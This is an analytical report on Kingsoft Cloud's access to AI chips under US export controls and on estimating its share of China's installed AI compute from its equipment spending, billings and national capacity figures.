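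Developers usually write AI software for Nvidia's programming tools, so engineers have to translate or rewrite the routines that do the heaviest calculations to run a model on another company's chip. They then check that the model gives equally good answers and adjust how it uses memory. A provider with several makes of chip must repeat much of this work for each popular model and send each job to hardware that can run it. Adding suppliers therefore makes Kingsoft Cloud less dependent on any one of them but increases its engineering costs.

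Chipmakers do some of that work themselves. The Chinese chip designer Cambricon has adapted its products to leading Chinese models, including GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen, according to *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Moore Threads, another designer, says customers have trained Chinese models on its chips, which would mean domestic hardware is no longer limited to inference.

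Cambricon and Moore Threads are growing fast from a small base. In the first half of 2026, Cambricon's revenue rose 108% to RMB6.0bn and Moore Threads' rose 147% to RMB1.7bn. Kingsoft Cloud spent RMB6.2bn on equipment in the same period, about 80% of their combined revenue. Unless it was by far their largest customer, it must have bought much of its equipment from others, whether Huawei, other Chinese designers, Nvidia or makers of ordinary servers and network gear.

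BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could breach US export rules, because their makers had probably used American technology without a licence. The warning could matter to Kingsoft Cloud, which is listed on Nasdaq and may still want licensed American chips.

Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu can meet some of their own needs with their Ascend, Zhenwu and Kunlun chips. They avoid paying another designer's profit margin and can decide whether their own cloud or an outside customer gets scarce chips first. They can also adapt their models and chips to each other, which makes it easier to switch from Nvidia.

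But chip designers still need factories to make their chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule further limits how foreign factories can accept orders for advanced chips from designers that BIS has not approved. Chinese designers therefore depend heavily on limited advanced manufacturing capacity at home. An in-house design does not end a shortage, since Alibaba expects cloud growth to slow until more of its own chips are ready.

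Tencent and ByteDance, which both have chip projects of undisclosed size, fall between these companies and Kingsoft Cloud. Tencent is also a major shareholder and customer of Enflame, a Chinese chip designer whose revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was nearly 16 times that of a year earlier. Tencent and ByteDance still need outside suppliers, as Kingsoft Cloud does, but can place much larger orders.

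### Who gains from scarcity

A chip shortage could favour large buyers and companies that design their own chips. A seller with too few chips has good reason to serve its biggest customers first, and the US volume limit on the H200 means all Chinese buyers compete for the same limited supply. Companies that design chips can keep them for their own use. But scarcity also raises rental prices without changing the cost of machines already bought, so a small provider could earn more from the accelerators it has.

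Kingsoft Cloud has raised prices on existing AI contracts, which suggests it has considerable bargaining power, since long-term customers would normally resist paying more. Management said that having customers in many industries lets the company move computing power between them and strengthens its position when negotiating prices.

Price rises on old capacity have so far added little to profit and have mostly helped to pay for new capacity. Gross margin in the third quarter was only 0.1 percentage points higher than a year earlier, 凤凰网 reported. Over the same period, depreciation and amortisation in the cost of revenue rose from RMB650m (about 26% of revenue) to RMB1.23bn (35%). Margins may improve as customers start using the newest machines.

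Higher prices have also hurt Kingsoft Cloud's sales to the public sector. Management said that rising supply prices had forced government agencies and state-owned companies to keep revising their budgets, which delayed their purchasing decisions. A shortage can therefore reduce demand in one part of the business while raising prices in another.

Rivals' results don't fully support either prediction. Tencent was short of chips in 2025 despite its size, yet Alibaba Cloud has been growing faster than Kingsoft Cloud. Kingsoft Cloud's heavy spending in the third quarter shows that larger buyers have not kept it from getting chips.

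So far, the chip shortage has helped Kingsoft Cloud's sales more clearly than its profits or market share. The November rule could bring it more customers by pushing Chinese AI work back from abroad, but it could also lead larger rivals to seek more chips in China. A long shortage would probably favour those rivals. Kingsoft Cloud must eventually replace its machines at the new prices, while Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu can meet part of their needs with their own chips.

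## Estimating Kingsoft Cloud's share of China's AI compute

Kingsoft Cloud probably holds about 2% of the AI compute installed in mainland China, with a plausible range of 1% to 4%. That is around 50,000 H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing performance. The estimate divides the size of the company's fleet, inferred from its spending and billings, by a national total that is itself uncertain.

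### What the share measures

Installed AI compute is the total rated performance of all accelerators in place, including idle ones. Training capacity is the part that developers use to train models. It changes constantly because developers can use the same accelerator for training one week and for handling users' requests the next.

Kingsoft Cloud's training share can't be worked out from public information. In its third-quarter statement, carried by 财新网, Kingsoft Corporation mentions both model training and high-volume inference for major customers but gives no split. Kingsoft Cloud may not know the exact split, since its rental customers choose their own workloads. The government's national total doesn't separate training from inference, and a cluster's size doesn't show which it is used for. For example, the AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei accelerators in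 Inner Mongolia for inference only, according to people familiar with the plan cited by TechNode (2026).

*AI Chip Owners*, by the research group Epoch AI, defines a chip's value in H100-equivalents as the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second divided by the H100's figure, which is 1,979 trillion according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, it uses their 16-bit speed instead.

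The conversion to H100-equivalents matters a great deal for a Chinese fleet. The ratios below are the H100-equivalents divided by the chip counts that the analyst Aqib Zakaria published in the newsletter ChinaTalk (*How Much Compute Does China Have?*).

| Accelerator | H100-equivalents per chip | 71,000 chips in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 1.00 | 71,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 54,000 |
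| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.34 | 24,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 0.32 | 22,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 11,000 |

These ratios compare rated speeds and ignore memory and software. The H20 has fast memory, so Zakaria considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference despite its low score. A provider with many H20s would have a small share of China's compute in these units but a larger share of the country's useful inference capacity.

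### How much AI compute China has

China had 2,592 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing" capacity at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier, according to an industry ministry official quoted by Xinhua in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) gives the ministry's June figure as 2,185 EFLOPS for 16-bit arithmetic (FP16). The September figure is presumably for FP16 too.

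An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. Dividing 2,592 EFLOPS by the 16-bit speed gives about 2.6m H100-equivalents. Using the 8-bit speed would wrongly give 1.3m and double Kingsoft Cloud's apparent share.

Independent researchers count chips instead. The table shows their totals next to the converted official one.

| Estimate | Date | H100-equivalents | What it includes |
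|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chips owned by Chinese companies | End of 2025 | Just over 1m | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, without smuggled ones |
| Zakaria, chips in China | Early 2026 | 1.8m | Legal imports, domestic chips and smuggled chips |
| Epoch AI, total implied by its smuggling estimate | End of 2025 | About 2.0m | The same three groups |
| Zakaria, all chips China can use | Early 2026 | 2.8m | The 1.8m above and 1.0m rented or built abroad |
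| Industry ministry | End of September 2026 | 2.6m | Intelligent computing capacity, with no breakdown |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest figure, with Chinese companies holding just over 5% of a world total of about 20m H100-equivalents. It excludes smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese designers. Zakaria counts 460,000 H100-equivalents of legal imports, 904,000 of domestic chips and 452,000 of smuggled ones. The 90% range for his full total is wide, at 1.8m to 4.8m, mostly because little is known about smuggling and foreign data centres. His ChinaTalk colleague Nick Corvino also reaches 2.8m in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by estimating how much computing China's AI workloads need. Corvino calls this approach less precise, so the match is only modest support for Zakaria's total.

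Smuggling alone could change the national total by more than a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 were smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6m. Epoch AI started with indictments and press investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted nearly 300,000. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, assuming that investigators find about a quarter of the trade. In a second calculation, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the likely sales of each. Epoch AI combined the two methods, which gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Its total is higher than Zakaria's partly because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell models.

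The official total measures capacity rather than use, so it probably includes idle machines. 周 and 唐 also give a national rack occupancy rate of 71.4%, but an occupied rack can still hold idle accelerators.

The official total has also grown suspiciously fast. Growth of 146% in a year means that China added about 1.6m H100-equivalents, more than all the legal imports and domestic chips in Zakaria's count. Licensed H200s may account for some of the increase. Better reporting may account for some too, because the ministry has been building an automated national monitoring system. IDC had forecast 2,782 EFLOPS for 2028 (Tao, 2025, *China's AI compute centers*), a level the official total had nearly reached by September 2026.

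The best denominator for Kingsoft Cloud is still the official 2.6m, because it has the same date as the company's latest accounts. It should exclude chips abroad, since Kingsoft Cloud is not known to have any. A reasonable range is 2.0m to 3.3m. The lower figure is Epoch AI's implied total for the end of 2025, with nothing added since. The upper figure applies the official growth rate for 2026 to that total. That rate uses a figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, which a reader of Zakaria's article quoted from a government speech.

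### Estimating the fleet from spending

Kingsoft Cloud's spending on equipment, including most leased equipment, was about RMB4.1bn in 2024, RMB8.2bn in 2025 and RMB14.7bn in the first nine months of 2026, for a total of RMB27.0bn. Counting only 2026 would leave out nearly half of that total, and using the annual report's narrower figure for 2025 would probably leave out leased machines.

Depreciation is a rough check on the total. If equipment lasts five years, the third-quarter charge of RMB1.23bn that 凤凰网 reported implies about RMB24.6bn of assets in service. This should differ somewhat from the total, because depreciation also covers older equipment and barely reflects machines that arrived in September.

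Part of the RMB27.0bn went to networks, storage, ordinary servers and buildings. The company does not say how much, so the central case assumes that 70%, or RMB18.9bn, went to AI servers. That is $2.7bn at the annual report's exchange rate of about RMB7 to the dollar.

The next step is to divide by the cost of one H100-equivalent, which varies widely:

- **Nvidia H20:** about $82,000. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18bn of these chips, equal to about 220,000 H100-equivalents.
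- **Huawei Ascend, first site:** about $68,000. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 123,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $8.4bn.
- **Huawei Ascend, second site:** about $79,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives 81,000 H100-equivalents and $6.4bn for Huawei's own data centre in the same region.
- **Recent Nvidia servers:** about $18,000. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5bn of servers, which Epoch AI equates to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

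The costs of the two Ascend sites include buildings, power equipment and networks. If those account for 30% of the total (another assumption), the servers cost about $52,000 per H100-equivalent on average. At that price, Kingsoft Cloud's $2.7bn would have bought about 52,000 H100-equivalents.

The low case uses the H20 price. It also replaces total spending with the RMB20.7bn of fixed assets on the balance sheet, which is lower because it is net of depreciation, and assumes that only 60% of those assets are AI servers. The result is 22,000. Nvidia's H20 sales to China stopped in April 2025, so most of Kingsoft Cloud's recent purchases must be other chips, but some Chinese chips have equally low ratings.

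The high case assumes that AI servers took 80% of spending and cost $30,000 per H100-equivalent, which gives 103,000 H100-equivalents. The allegedly diverted Supermicro servers would fall in this price range after the 50% to 100% resale markup that Epoch AI describes. The price is a benchmark for modern Nvidia hardware such as the H200, and there is no evidence that Kingsoft Cloud bought diverted chips. It would also be reasonable for Ascend servers if Epoch AI has overestimated their cost. At $18,000 the company could have bought about 174,000 H100-equivalents, but that price depends on Blackwell chips that it cannot legally import.

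### Estimating the fleet from billings

Kingsoft Cloud's AI gross billings of RMB1.68bn in the third quarter imply an annual rate of about RMB6.7bn. At an illustrative price of RMB10 per accelerator-hour, one accelerator rented continuously brings in RMB87,600 a year, so RMB6.7bn corresponds to about 77,000 accelerators. Excluding about RMB0.5bn of annual MaaS revenue leaves RMB6.2bn, or about 71,000 accelerators.

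Continuous paid use is a reasonable assumption for long-term rentals. The assumed price is a bigger problem, because Kingsoft Cloud does not break down its billings by chip or by hour. Using a single price for every chip also makes little sense when an H800 has nearly seven times the rated performance of an H20.

The company's costs suggest a more realistic hourly price for each type of chip. If AI servers account for 70% of third-quarter depreciation, their depreciation equals about half of AI billings. A server that lasts five years loses a fifth of its purchase price each year, so at that ratio it would have to earn about 40% of its purchase price annually. This works out at about RMB4 an hour for an H20, RMB13 for an Ascend 910C and RMB10 for a chip with the H100's performance at the high-case cost.

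At these prices, RMB6.2bn of annual billings corresponds to 27,000 H100-equivalents in the low case, 43,000 in the central case and 74,000 in the high case. These figures count capacity that customers were paying for during the quarter. The central figure is lower than the 52,000 estimated from spending, as expected, because Kingsoft Cloud spent RMB8.45bn that quarter and much of the new equipment would not yet have been earning revenue.

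| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment, RMB bn | 20.7 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Proportion spent on AI servers | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Server cost per H100-equivalent | $82,000 | $52,000 | $30,000 |
| Fleet estimated from spending | 22,000 | 52,000 | 103,000 |
| Fleet estimated from billings | 27,000 | 43,000 | 74,000 |
| Share of 2.6m, from spending | 0.8% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of 2.6m, from billings | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.8% |

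Both routes use the same hardware costs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. A published contract price for a known chip would make the billing route an independent check. Recent price rises also add uncertainty, since higher prices would mean fewer accelerators for the same billings.

Cost per H100-equivalent, which mostly reflects the mix of chips, affects the result more than any other assumption. With everything else at its central value, lowering the cost from $82,000 to $30,000 raises the spending estimate from 33,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents, or from 1.3% to 3.4% of the national total. Raising the proportion spent on AI servers from 60% to 80% moves the share only from 1.7% to 2.3%, and lowering the national total from 3.3m to 2.0m moves it from 1.6% to 2.6%. If Kingsoft Cloud disclosed its purchases by chip type, the range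 would shrink considerably.

### Checking the result against larger fleets

Kingsoft Cloud spent RMB3.3bn in the second quarter of 2026, equal to 2.6% of the RMB126bn that Jefferies estimated for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu combined. It spent an average of RMB4.9bn a quarter over the first nine months, or 3.9% of that sum. Its share of national spending must be lower than either percentage, because ByteDance, Huawei, the telecoms operators and state-funded data centres also buy accelerators.

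This makes the high case less likely. The comparison is imperfect because one quarter may not represent the year, and the three rivals also spend on foreign data centres and on equipment unrelated to AI. ByteDance publishes no comparable figure, and Huawei's company-wide spending would also include its phone and network businesses.

Epoch AI's site estimates give a better idea of physical scale. Epoch AI uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power a data centre can use, then works out how many chips that power could support. The table separates these estimates from projections and reported plans.

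| Fleet | Size in H100-equivalents | Cost | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger | 81,000 | $6.4bn | Estimate for August 2026 |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 123,000 | $8.4bn | Estimate for May 2026 |
| Huawei, Horinger | 141,000 | $13.3bn | Projection for early 2028 |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 388,000 | $26.5bn | Projection for the third quarter of 2027 |
| DeepSeek, Inner Mongolia | About 78,000 | Not given | Press report of a plan |

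The DeepSeek figure is for 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips, converted at the rate implied by Epoch AI's projection for Horinger. Epoch AI says ByteDance may own and use the chips at Ulanqab, but labels this speculative. Each of the two operating sites probably holds more AI compute than Kingsoft Cloud's entire fleet.

Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that supplies them, and the estimate for Kingsoft Cloud does the same so that the comparison between companies is consistent. Xiaomi, Kingsoft Corporation and their affiliates account for 26.5% of Kingsoft Cloud's revenue. If they use the same proportion of its accelerators, that is about 13,000 H100-equivalents. Listing these as Xiaomi's or Kingsoft Corporation's own compute as well would count them twice.

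The accelerators that larger rivals keep for their own use probably explain much of the gap between this result and Kingsoft Cloud's 5% share of AI cloud revenue in 2025.
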